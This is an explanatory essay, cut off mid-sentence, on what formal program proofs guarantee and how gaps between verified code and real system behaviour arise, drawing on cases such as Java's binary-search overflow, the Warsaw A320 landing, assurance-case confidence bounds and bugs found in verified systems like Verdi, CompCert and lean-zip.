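# From Verified Code to System Behaviour: What a Formal Proof Guarantees and How the Gap Is Closed

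## What does a proof about a piece of code establish?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program has a stated property. Engineers apply it mostly to source code, but also to compiled binaries, control software, network configurations and models of communication protocols. An *artifact* is any of these that someone wants to verify. The property must be written down precisely as a *specification*. A specification differs from a *requirement*, which is what people need to be true in the world, whether or not anyone has expressed it in logic.

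A proof also needs a *formal semantics*, which is a mathematical definition of what every construct in the language does (or every instruction of the processor, if the artifact is a binary). Even a line as simple as `x := x + 1` needs such a definition before anyone can prove anything about it. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) defines program verification as the proof of a property against a formal model of a program and of the environment it runs in. The established C verifiers CBMC, VCC and Frama-C use different models of memory, so when two of them prove what looks like the same property of the same file, the theorems may still differ.

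A proof shows that an artifact meets a specification under a given semantics. Whether the running system does what people need depends on further conditions, about both the code and its surroundings.

### Four levels of validity

Generated code can be "valid" in several senses. The weakest is that it parses, meaning it follows the grammar of its language. A stronger sense is that it type-checks, meaning it uses each piece of data in a way that fits its type. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in TypeScript. A half-written function has converted its input to a number, `num`, and is about to call `parseInt`, which accepts only a string. The compiler rejects the completion `parseInt(num, 10)`, even though it is grammatical, and accepts `parseInt(num.toString())`. In the paper's tests of open models, all small by present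 standards, type errors made up 94% of compilation errors and grammar errors the other 6%.

Passing the type checker still proves little. The function in that example should decide whether a piece of text is an integer, but a version that returned "yes" for every text would also type-check.

A proof can establish one chosen property for all runs of a program, most often that it never crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and Theorem in which an AI agent proved this for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, for every input under 64 megabytes. Each entry point is a fuzz harness, a short program originally written to feed random bytes to the library. A harness typically calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof does not cover other ways of using the library. As an example, Lim and colleagues wrote a small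 library whose harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. This harness provably never crashes, but a client that legally reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream makes the library copy 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data.

The strongest level is full functional correctness, where the specification fixes what the artifact must compute. Real projects tend to mix levels. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. They proved the hash functions, the AES cipher and the key-exchange function X25519 functionally correct against a mathematical model. For the post-quantum schemes and the network protocols, they proved only the absence of run-time errors, meaning no overflow, no access outside an array and no reading of uninitialised data. In the code for SSH, a protocol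 for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had specified the formula. The initial handshake also succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

SPARK users have names for how much has been established about a piece of code. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* lists five levels, which are stone (the code is valid SPARK), bronze (correct initialisation and data flow), silver (no run-time errors), gold (key integrity properties) and platinum (full functional proof). The faulty SSH code was silver, which a reader could not have learned from the label "verified" alone.

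### Hoare triples

The usual notation for a functional specification goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced what people now call the Hoare triple. Modern texts write it as

{P} C {Q}

Here C is a program, P a *precondition* and Q a *postcondition*. The notation means that if P is true before C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), an AI system that writes proofs about code, still uses this format, taking a program, a precondition and a postcondition as input.

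Hoare's own example was division by repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the non-negative integers:

{true} r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1) {x = r + y·q and r < y}

The precondition "true" imposes no requirements. The postcondition states that q and r are the quotient and remainder of x divided by y. The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true when the loop begins and remains true after every pass. The invariant here is x = r + y·q. It is true at the start because r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which preserves the invariant because (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q. When the loop stops, y ≤ r is false, so r < y. Together with the invariant, this proves the postcondition.

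Because of the words "and C finishes", the triple covers only runs that end. With y = 0 the loop runs forever, and the triple is still true. Hoare stated this limit explicitly. Proving such a triple establishes *partial correctness*; *total correctness* also requires a proof that the program terminates.

The proof covers every input because its argument doesn't depend on particular values of x and y. A test that divides 17 by 5 and gets 3, remainder 2, checks only one pair. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

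ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post about writing a decompressor for the Zstandard format, compares testing and proof on one function. The function builds a decoding table from a list of symbol probabilities, and the format's public standard supplies three sample tables to test it against. The theorem establishes that every table the function can produce has the right size, gives each symbol the right number of states, and has only valid states as targets. It also establishes that, for each symbol that occurs and each target state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that target. Three samples could hardly establish these properties for every table. But the theorem assumes that the function returns a table, so a function that never returned one would also satisfy it. Testing against the three samples would rule out such a function.

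### Refinement

Often the natural specification is itself a kind of program, simpler and more permissive than the real one. The proof must then show *refinement*. The survey *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) defines this as inclusion of behaviours, meaning that the specification allows everything the real program can do.

behaviours(concrete) ⊆ behaviours(abstract)

Suppose the abstract program takes a sorted list and a key that occurs in it, and returns any position where the key occurs. For the list 3, 7, 7, 7, 9 and the key 7, it may return 1, 2 or 3, counting from zero. A search that looks at the middle first returns 2, and a scan from the left returns 1. Both refine the abstract program, but code that returned 4 would not.

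If every run that the abstract program allows has some property, such as returning a position that holds the key, then every run of the concrete program has it too. People can therefore reason about the short abstract program instead of the long concrete one. Refinements also chain. If C refines B and B refines A, then C refines A, so a team can work from a specification to working code in stages. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), used this approach to prove that its C code behaves as the specification prescribes "and nothing more".

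### The proof assistant and its kernel

Hoare called his twelve-line proof of the division program "excessively tedious". The proofs in OSS-Verify are typically about 600,000 lines long. Nobody reads these proofs, and the right software makes reading them unnecessary.

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs and have them checked. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. A small component called the *kernel*, unrelated to an operating system's kernel, does the checking. It accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of the logic, so the method used to find the proof can be elaborate and unreliable. In Lean, the kernel checks the result of every automated proof procedure in a basic logical language, so a bug in the procedure can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. Kernels can have bugs too, so Lean has several,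 written in different programming languages, that can check the same proof. Even very long proofs can be checked. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude in November 2026, and Lean's checker accepted the proof, which took roughly 17 million lines of Lean.

Some verifiers do not have a small kernel. SPARK's prover relies mainly on automatic solvers, which are large programs, so its users have to trust more software.

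The kernel checks whether the proof proves the statement. As the Lean manual warns, this doesn't establish that the statement is the one somebody intended, so a person has to check that by reading the theorem and the definitions behind it. Those definitions include the semantics, which in one very famous proof did not match the machine's behaviour.

### Binary search and the missing overflow

Binary search finds a key in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the key, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), and tested it as well. Two decades later Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the program contained a bug. He had written the version in Java's standard library himself, with the same bug, and it had sat there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The fault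 is in the line that computes the middle:

`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

A correctness proof requires this line to yield a position between `low` and `high`. It does so for mathematical integers. If low ≤ high, then low + low ≤ low + high ≤ high + high, and halving each sum and rounding down gives low ≤ midpoint ≤ high.

A Java `int`, however, has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If a search of a very large array reaches low = 1,200,000,000 and high = 1,500,000,000, their true sum is 2,700,000,000, which is over that limit. Java's addition wraps around, in effect subtracting 2³² = 4,294,967,296, and gives −1,594,967,296. Half of that is −797,483,648, but the correct midpoint is 1,350,000,000. Arrays have no negative positions, so a Java program stops with an error, while in C the outcome is unpredictable.

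The reasoning about the midpoint is correct, but it applies to addition on an infinite set of numbers, whereas Java's "+" works on a finite set and wraps around. In his 1969 paper, Hoare listed three ways a computer might treat overflow (never finishing the operation, sticking at the largest number, or wrapping around) and warned that proved properties need not hold on a machine that violates the axiom chosen. His division program happens to be safe because, for positive y, it never forms a number larger than x, but binary search can add two numbers large enough to overflow.

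The Java version still satisfies partial correctness. An overflowing sum always gives a negative index, for which Java always raises an error, so the method never returns a wrong position. However, it is not guaranteed to return. An attempt to prove the absence of run-time errors, SPARK's silver level, would have failed at this line, because the proof has to show that the addition cannot overflow.

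One repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`. With the numbers above, this is 1,200,000,000 plus 150,000,000, and no intermediate result exceeds `high`. Bloch's first repair for C was itself flawed, because it added the two signed numbers before converting the result, and the 1999 C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined. He corrected it in 2008.

*A survey of binary search* recounts that programmers have argued since about whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. Bloch concluded that proving a program is not enough and that one must test it too. That is fair, but Bentley did test his program, and the bug appears only in arrays of roughly a billion elements, a size Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. A proof with the right model of arithmetic would have revealed the bug without anyone building such an array.

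### The trusted computing base and the verification boundary

Bentley's theorem applied to Java only if Java's addition was ordinary addition. Every proof about code depends on assumptions like this. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for the proved guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. Ringer and colleagues trace the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. They divide the base into formal models of components (such as a processor), components without a formal model (perhaps the linker or the operating system), and the tools that check the proof.

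The trusted base can be small. Users of *Whiel* (2026), a platform that certifies Hoare triples in Lean, have to trust the Lean kernel and the formal definitions of the platform's commands and of a valid triple. Proofs about software on real machines depend on more. OSS-Verify's trusted base includes the harnesses and theorem statements, the models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux processes, and the Rocq checker, together with the compiler, operating system and hardware that the checker relies on. Philipp's trusted base includes the compiler that translates SPARK into machine code, because the proofs are about the source code.

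The *verification boundary* separates the code a proof covers from the code it does not. In seL4's ARM version, about 340 lines of assembly are outside it, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, as are about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code. The verified code is about 10,000 lines long.

Code outside the boundary is part of the trusted base only if the proof's guarantees depend on how it behaves. An ordinary application running on seL4 is unverified, but the kernel's guarantees hold whatever the application does. An unverified driver for a device with direct memory access has to be trusted, because the device can write to memory without going through the processor and could overwrite the kernel. The trusted base also includes the hardware.

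seL4's record suggests that faults are most likely to turn up in what the proof doesn't cover. Since the functional correctness proof of 2009, the kernel's verified code has had no functional correctness defects, while its developers have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about the compiler and hardware.

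## What else must be true for the whole system to behave as required?

A proof about code covers only what happens inside the computer, but most requirements concern things outside it. Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) uses a lift as an example. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the control program has no direct access to the car's position. It can switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction, and read a sensor at each floor. Whether the car stops in the right place also depends on several facts about the lift that Jackson lists. For example, the sensor for upward travel is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches before halting once the motor goes off.

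Suppose a rising car must halt within a quarter of an inch of the floor. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels 8 more inches after the motor goes off. If the motor goes off the moment the sensor comes on, the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the program reacts late and the car rises half an inch in the meantime, it halts a quarter of an inch above the floor. The program therefore has half an inch of travel in which to react, or 0.05 seconds for a car rising at 10 inches a second. So the specification is that the program must switch the motor off within 0.05 seconds of the sensor at the requested floor coming on. This specification refers only to signals that the program can read or send.

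### The four-step argument

Suppose someone now proves that the program meets this specification. The passengers can rely on the lift if four things are true:

1. The program satisfies the specification in the model, so every run that the formal semantics allows switches the motor off in time.
2. Everything the program really does on the lift's computer is something the model allows.
3. The environment assumptions hold. The sensor comes on where it should, the car rises at 10 inches a second, and it halts after 8 more inches.
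4. The specification and the environment assumptions together imply the requirement.

Let S, E and R be the sets of possible histories in which the specification, the environment assumptions and the requirement are true. The argument is then

behaviours(real) ⊆ behaviours(model) ⊆ S, and S ∩ E ⊆ R

If the lift's actual history also lies in E, it lies in R. This conclusion is certain as long as all four statements are true. If one is false, the car may still stop in the right place, but the argument no longer guarantees it. For example, if a worn brake lets the car run on for 9 inches instead of 8, the car will stop between 0.75 and 1.25 inches too high, even though the program and its proof are unchanged.

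A proof can show whether the program meets its specification in the model and, once someone has written the specification, assumptions and requirement formally, whether the first two imply the third (for the lift, the arithmetic above is the proof). The claim about the real execution is partly provable. A team can prove that a compiler preserves a program's meaning, or that a processor's circuit design follows its instruction manual, but only testing and experience support the claim that a particular chip behaves as designed. Assumptions about the environment also rest on observation. For example, somebody has to measure the lift's stopping distance, and measure it again as the brake wears, though assumptions about other software may themselves be provable.

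### Specification plus domain knowledge

This way of relating code to the world comes from Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who developed it during the 1990s. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, traces it from their first joint paper in 1992 to "A reference model for requirements and specifications", which they published in 2000 with Carl and Elsa Gunter. Its central formula is an entailment:

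E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be deduced from those on its left. E is the *domain knowledge*, which is what is true of the environment whatever the program does. The 2000 paper adds a similar formula for the computer, M, P ⊢ S, in which P is the program and M describes the platform that runs it. Together, the two formulas give E, M, P ⊢ R.

Michael Jackson points out that the specification allows a division of labour. Programmers can work from S without knowing anything about lifts, and lift engineers can reason from S without reading the program. The risk is that no one takes responsibility for E, especially when the programmers receive only S.

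The assumptions must also be consistent with each other and with the specification. In their University of Waterloo lecture slides, *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) require a separate check for this. The check is needed because any statement follows from a contradiction. If one line of E gives the stopping distance as 8 inches and another, copied from an older manual, gives it as 6, then E and S entail every requirement, even one that the car stop a yard above the floor.

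In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde divides domain knowledge into properties that hold by natural law, hypotheses, such as "handbrakes are never used below −50°", and expectations about people, such as "a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator". A hypothesis can stop being true, and an expectation may need a written procedure or training to make it true. His running example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that met this specification could release the brake of a parked car.

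Jackson saw a deeper difficulty in fitting formal terms to the world. Engineers have built computers so carefully that a programmer can, for practical purposes, treat the instruction manual as exact, but any general statement about the rest of the world may have unlimited exceptions. His remedy is the *designation*, a written rule for recognising when a formal term applies. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because "the valve is shut" had no clear designation. Even good designations leave borderline cases, and he concludes that a claim about a system can be no more accurate than the fit between its terms and the world.

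### The thrust reversers at Warsaw

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a storm and ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. Teachers of requirements engineering often use the accident as an example, usually in the simplified form told by Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, who credits the underlying view of requirements to Michael Jackson. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft by directing engine exhaust forwards. Using them in the air would be dangerous, so the software has to lock them until the aircraft is on the ground. Atlee and colleagues lay out the reasoning in four lines, where ⇔ means "exactly when":

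- R (requirement): reverse thrust is available ⇔ the aircraft is moving on the runway
- S (specification): reverse thrust is available ⇔ the software receives wheel pulses
- D1 (assumption): the software receives wheel pulses ⇔ the wheels are turning
- D2 (assumption): the wheels are turning ⇔ the aircraft is moving on the runway

R follows from S, D1 and D2. On a flooded runway, however, tyres can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without turning. The aircraft is then moving while its wheels are still, so D2 is false. The sensor correctly sends no pulses and the software correctly keeps the reversers locked, so S and D1 are still true, but R is false. A proof of the software against S would have succeeded, and so would any tests against S.

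Daniel Jackson advises stating critical properties in terms of the physical effects that people care about, even though properties close to the software are easier to write. For a radiotherapy machine, the critical property is that the patient doesn't receive an excessive dose, and computing the beam settings correctly is only a means to it. He argues that if the Airbus requirement had referred to the aircraft being on the ground, someone might have examined the assumption that wheel pulses were equivalent to that.

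The textbook story of the accident fits the wheel brakes better than the reversers. According to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the reversers and the spoilers (panels that destroy the wings' lift) depended on compression of the landing gear's shock absorbers, not on wheel rotation. Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, quotes the crew manual, which also makes a "main gear compressed" signal a condition for reverse thrust. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers started to work only after the left gear touched down. The wheel brakes, which did depend on wheel rotation, began about four seconds after that.

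With the facts corrected, the false assumption is that an aircraft has landed if and only if both legs of its main landing gear are compressed. For nine seconds, this aircraft was touching the runway on one side while its wings still carried much of its weight. A designation of "landed" has to settle borderline cases like this one. The software's delay was also only one of the causes. The crew had come in about 20 knots above the recommended speed, with a tailwind above the permitted limit, and the investigators calculated that a landing in those conditions needed more runway than there was.

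### Can a proof say anything about a physical machine?

Computer scientists and philosophers argued over these gaps between 1979 and 1989, at times bitterly. The first attack was on the proofs themselves. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, simplify it and use it elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. They said nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull, so those proofs would earn no trust.

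Small proof-checking kernels have largely resolved this objection for proofs, since trust in a proof no longer depends on people reading it. But the objection still applies to the specification. De Millo and his co-authors also observed that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. People therefore have to argue about specifications much as mathematicians do about theorems.

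Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with a false alarm from October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Proving that the system met its specification would not have helped, because the specification made no allowance for the moon. Smith argued that a program proof relates the program to another description, a specification written in terms of some model of the world. But computers act on the world itself, and no proof covers the relation between the model and the world. In the terms of the four-step argument, he was asking whether the environment assumptions hold and whether they include everything that matters.

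The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that one can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn what it does only by observing it. He concluded that no proof can establish how a real machine will behave. Ten prominent researchers signed a letter accusing him of distorting the aims of verification and criticising the journal for publishing the article. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), treated the quarrel as a familiar problem of applied mathematics, where a theorem about a physical thing is always about a model of it.

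Fetzer was right that proof gives no certainty about the machine, and proving more does not change this. A team could verify the compiler, then the processor's design against its instruction manual, then the circuits that implement the design. Each proof replaces an assumption with one about a lower level. The last assumption is roughly that the factory made a particular chip as designed, that the chip stays within its voltage and temperature limits, and that no stray particle flips a bit. This assumption cannot become a theorem because it is about a physical object, not a description.

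Fetzer's argument does not rule out conditional guarantees. A proof can completely establish that if this processor executes its instructions as the manual describes, this program never writes outside its memory. Fetzer accepted this and called it relative verification. His argument is also no reason to prefer testing. A passed test shows what the machine did once, and predicting the next run from it requires the same kind of assumption about the hardware.

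A conditional guarantee is very useful when its condition is well supported, as conditions about processors usually are. Millions of copies of a processor run all kinds of programs every day, and each run is some evidence that the chip behaves as its manual describes. A newly written program has no such record, so the proof in effect replaces a question about new code with one about a much older and better-observed component. The proof also helps diagnose failures, because if a system violates a proved property, one of the proof's premises must be false. In the binary search example, the false premise was that computer addition never overflows.

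A disagreement about what programs are lay behind the whole dispute. In *Making Software Meaningful*, Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) recall Edsger Dijkstra's view that a computer can only manipulate symbols, and Terry Winograd's reply that the computers around him issued payroll cheques and kept his car's brakes from locking. They add that research then split between one group that built languages for modelling what software does in its setting and another that built tools for verifying code, often limited to low-level properties or to infrastructure such as compilers and file systems. As a result, few projects have a complete formal argument from code to requirement.

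### Assurance cases and the sum of doubts

Engineers who need to justify a whole system write an *assurance case*, which Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, describes as a structured argument grounded on evidence about the system and its environment. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) structures the case like Zave and Jackson's formula, so that the required properties follow from the system's own properties and the environmental assumptions. It also recommends that reviewing a case cost at most a tenth as much as building the case. Daniel Jackson adds that the case should note every assumption it doesn't justify, so that it is clear who will be responsible for each one.

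For the lift, the top claim would be that the car halts within a quarter of an inch of the floor. It would be supported by the machine-checked proof, evidence that the computer executes the program faithfully, measurements of the sensor and the brake, and the calculation that links the specification to where the car stops relative to the floor. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a method for writing such cases that also records *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false, and the engineers' response to each. For example, "the brake wears and the stopping distance grows" is a defeater for the 8-inch assumption, and the engineers could respond by scheduling repeat measurements.

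Some doubt remains about each part, and there is a simple limit on how much it can amount to. Suppose the argument depends on five assumptions, A₁ to A₅, and the chance that any given one is false is at most 1%. Then

P(at least one is false) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(A₅ is false) ≤ 5%

The inequality holds because the sum counts every way of going wrong at least once, and counts those in which several assumptions fail together more than once. It does not require the assumptions to be independent. If each of the five has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 5% when no two can fail together, about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) when they are independent, and 1% when all five always fail together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound but mistakenly states that independence makes it an equality, which instead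 requires that no two assumptions can fail together.

Small doubts quickly add up to more than the total allowed. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fragment of a safety case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven parts, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. When they instead gave three of its claims illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, the doubts across the fragment added up to more than 100%, so the bound no longer guaranteed any minimum confidence in the conclusion.

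These percentages also need a time period. If an assumption about the runway fails on one landing in a hundred, independently each time, the chance that it fails at least once in a hundred landings is about 63%. So 1% doubt about a single landing is a much weaker claim than 1% doubt about the life of the aircraft.

Showing by observation alone that a system rarely fails takes a lot of testing. Daniel Jackson reports that a claim of at most one failure per thousand inputs, at 99% confidence, takes about 5,000 tests without a failure. Ladkin gives the target for the A320's flight control system as one failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing can support stronger claims if there is already good reason to think the system is free of critical faults. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from 95% confidence that it is, and calculate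 that after n hours without failure, another 10n hours without a critical failure are likely. A proof can supply part of that initial confidence, but only about the faults it excludes.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine such judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a method that takes account of how an argument divides its claims into parts. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) replaces the single probability with three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim.

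None of these calculations covers an assumption that nobody has written down, such as the assumption at Thule that there would be no moon. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that outsiders search the case for defeaters. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

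## Where have formally verified systems failed?

seL4's record of defects comes from its own developers. Outside researchers have also searched verified software for bugs, and their findings show which of a proof's premises tend to be false in practice.

### Distributed systems and their shims

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on a group of servers that keep copies of the same data, so the service can continue if one server crashes. A protocol for exchanging messages keeps the copies consistent, and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. IronFleet and Verdi are designed to make the group look like a single server to its clients. Chapar is designed to provide a weaker property,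 causal consistency, which means roughly that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

The team read the code, tested it while disturbing the network and the disk, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim* or in the libraries and runtime it uses. The shim is the unverified code that connects verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Another three bugs were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. The team also searched specifically for protocol mistakes and found none.

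Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces. It received requests over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes without marking where each request ends. A read returns whatever has arrived so far, so a 2,000-byte request may come as 1,400 bytes and then 600. Verdi's shim assumed that a single read would return the whole request, so it tried to decode the first piece alone, and the resulting error crashed the server. The fix is to buffer the pieces until the request is complete. Verdi's proof covered how the servers process complete requests, so the crash doesn't contradict it.

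In Chapar, a duplicated packet could lead to a wrong answer. Its servers sent each other updates over UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. In the team's test, clients A, B and C each use a different server:

1. Client A sets `key` to "NA" and then to "Request". A's server sends both updates to the other servers.
2. Client B reads "Request" and sets `key-effect` to "Reply".
3. The network delivers A's first update to C's server a second time, and that server sets `key` back to "NA".
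4. Client C reads "Reply" from `key-effect` and then "NA" from `key`.

Client C sees the reply but not the request that prompted it, which violates causal consistency. Before applying an update, a Chapar server checks that it has already applied all of that update's dependencies. An old update always passes this check, so the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. The published algorithm that Chapar implements assumes a reliable network, but the shim did not make UDP reliable.

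Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Proving that the servers keep responding was not a goal of either Verdi or Chapar, so their theorems still hold for a server that has stopped, just as a partial-correctness triple holds for a program that never terminates.

One of these crashes occurred in a function that Rocq had generated from proved code. When a Verdi server that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up, another server used this recursive function to list them and exhausted its stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime, because the proof did not cover memory use. The bug resembles the binary search bug, except that the proof assumed unlimited memory rather than unlimited integers.

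IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs, but it had all three tool bugs, two of which could lead the verifier to accept an incorrect program. Its specification also didn't require the server to execute each request exactly once. If a client asked to withdraw 100 dollars, got no reply and sent the request again, the specification would allow the server to withdraw the money twice. IronFleet's code recognised such duplicates, but it still passed verification after the team disabled that feature by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew of the omission and did not take the property they had proved to include exactly-once execution. The other specification bug was in a Chapar client, where an assertion could never fail because it repeated a condition that the program had just tested.

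The team then built a test kit. It runs the shim without the verified code and simulates behaviour that networks and operating systems are allowed to show, such as duplicated packets and half-finished disk writes. It also disables pieces of the implementation to check whether verification then fails. The kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing the exhausted stack, the useless assertion and one of the tool bugs. But the team already knew about these bugs when it designed the kit, so the figure does not predict how many unknown bugs the kit would find in another system. A better argument for this kind of testing is that the interface code is small, typically a few hundred lines.

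### Fuzzing lean-zip

lean-zip is an implementation of the zlib compression format that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is about a round trip. For every byte array *d* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level *l*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = ok *d*

Here "ok" means that decompression succeeds. The theorem does not cover larger inputs or data compressed by another program. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method and the checksum.

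kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI model Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early, and then asked Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which executed the library 105,823,818 times on varied inputs, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover.

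The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, where the 24 are for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine this sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴, an integer overflow like the one in Java's binary search. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the runtime gets only 23 bytes, and the program then reads a file into them as if there were room for n. A 156-byte ZIP archive can trigger this by declaring that its contents have that size. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was pending when the blogger last updated the post.

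The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which the agents had proved no theorems. If an archive declares a size of several exabytes, the program requests that much memory and crashes. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the declared size with the size of the file.

The absence of memory errors is limited evidence for the proofs, because Lean itself prevents most such errors and even the unproved archive reader had none of its own. The tools Claude used check for crashes and invalid memory use, so the 105 million runs did little to test whether lean-zip's output is correct, which is the subject of the round-trip theorem.

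### Bugs in a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program does. It has had more scrutiny than most verified software. Csmith, a testing tool, generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. In 2011 its developers, Xuejun Yang and colleagues, reported that it had found more than 325 bugs in C compilers. In about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, it found bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the source text, but, according to kirancodes.me, none in the verified optimisation passes.

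A decade later, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examined everything that CompCert's theorem assumes. It describes several bugs that developers had found and fixed in these unverified parts. The proof ends at a data structure that represents assembly instructions, and unverified code turns this structure into text. That code once printed the operands of a rarely used instruction in the wrong order. In a variant of CompCert for another processor, it printed "and" where the data structure contained "nand", which gives the opposite result for every bit. The assembler cannot catch such mistakes, because the printed instruction is valid.

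Another bug concerned copying a block of memory. CompCert's proof treats the copy as a single instruction, but the processors have no such instruction, so unverified code expands it into a sequence of real ones. That code has to check whether some of the registers it uses are the same register. On four processor architectures this check was wrong, so CompCert could produce incorrect programs without warning.

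Monniaux and Boulmé also found errors in CompCert's model of assembly that had not yet caused harm. The model lists the registers that each operation may overwrite, and on three architectures some of these lists were incomplete. The compiler happened never to keep lasting data in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct against the faulty model, and shipped a compiler that generated wrong code. A false assumption that is harmless when a proof is finished can therefore become dangerous after a later change, even if that change is also proved correct.

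Monniaux and Boulmé worry less about the proof assistant, Rocq, although its developers have found about one critical bug a year in it. They think it highly unlikely that someone would trigger one by accident, use it to prove a faulty optimisation, and then also miss the fault in testing.

### The dispute over libcrux

In the cases so far, the faults were mostly in unverified code. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) also reports errors in specifications and proofs. He studied two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, libcrux and hpke-rs. The developers of libcrux translate parts of its Rust code into F*, a language for writing and checking proofs. The other library, hpke-rs, encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Cryspen later moved this work to a spin-off, CE Labs (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), and Kobeissi's paper now uses that name for the developer.

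Kobeissi describes thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specification or proof code. He sorts them into five types of failure, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises:

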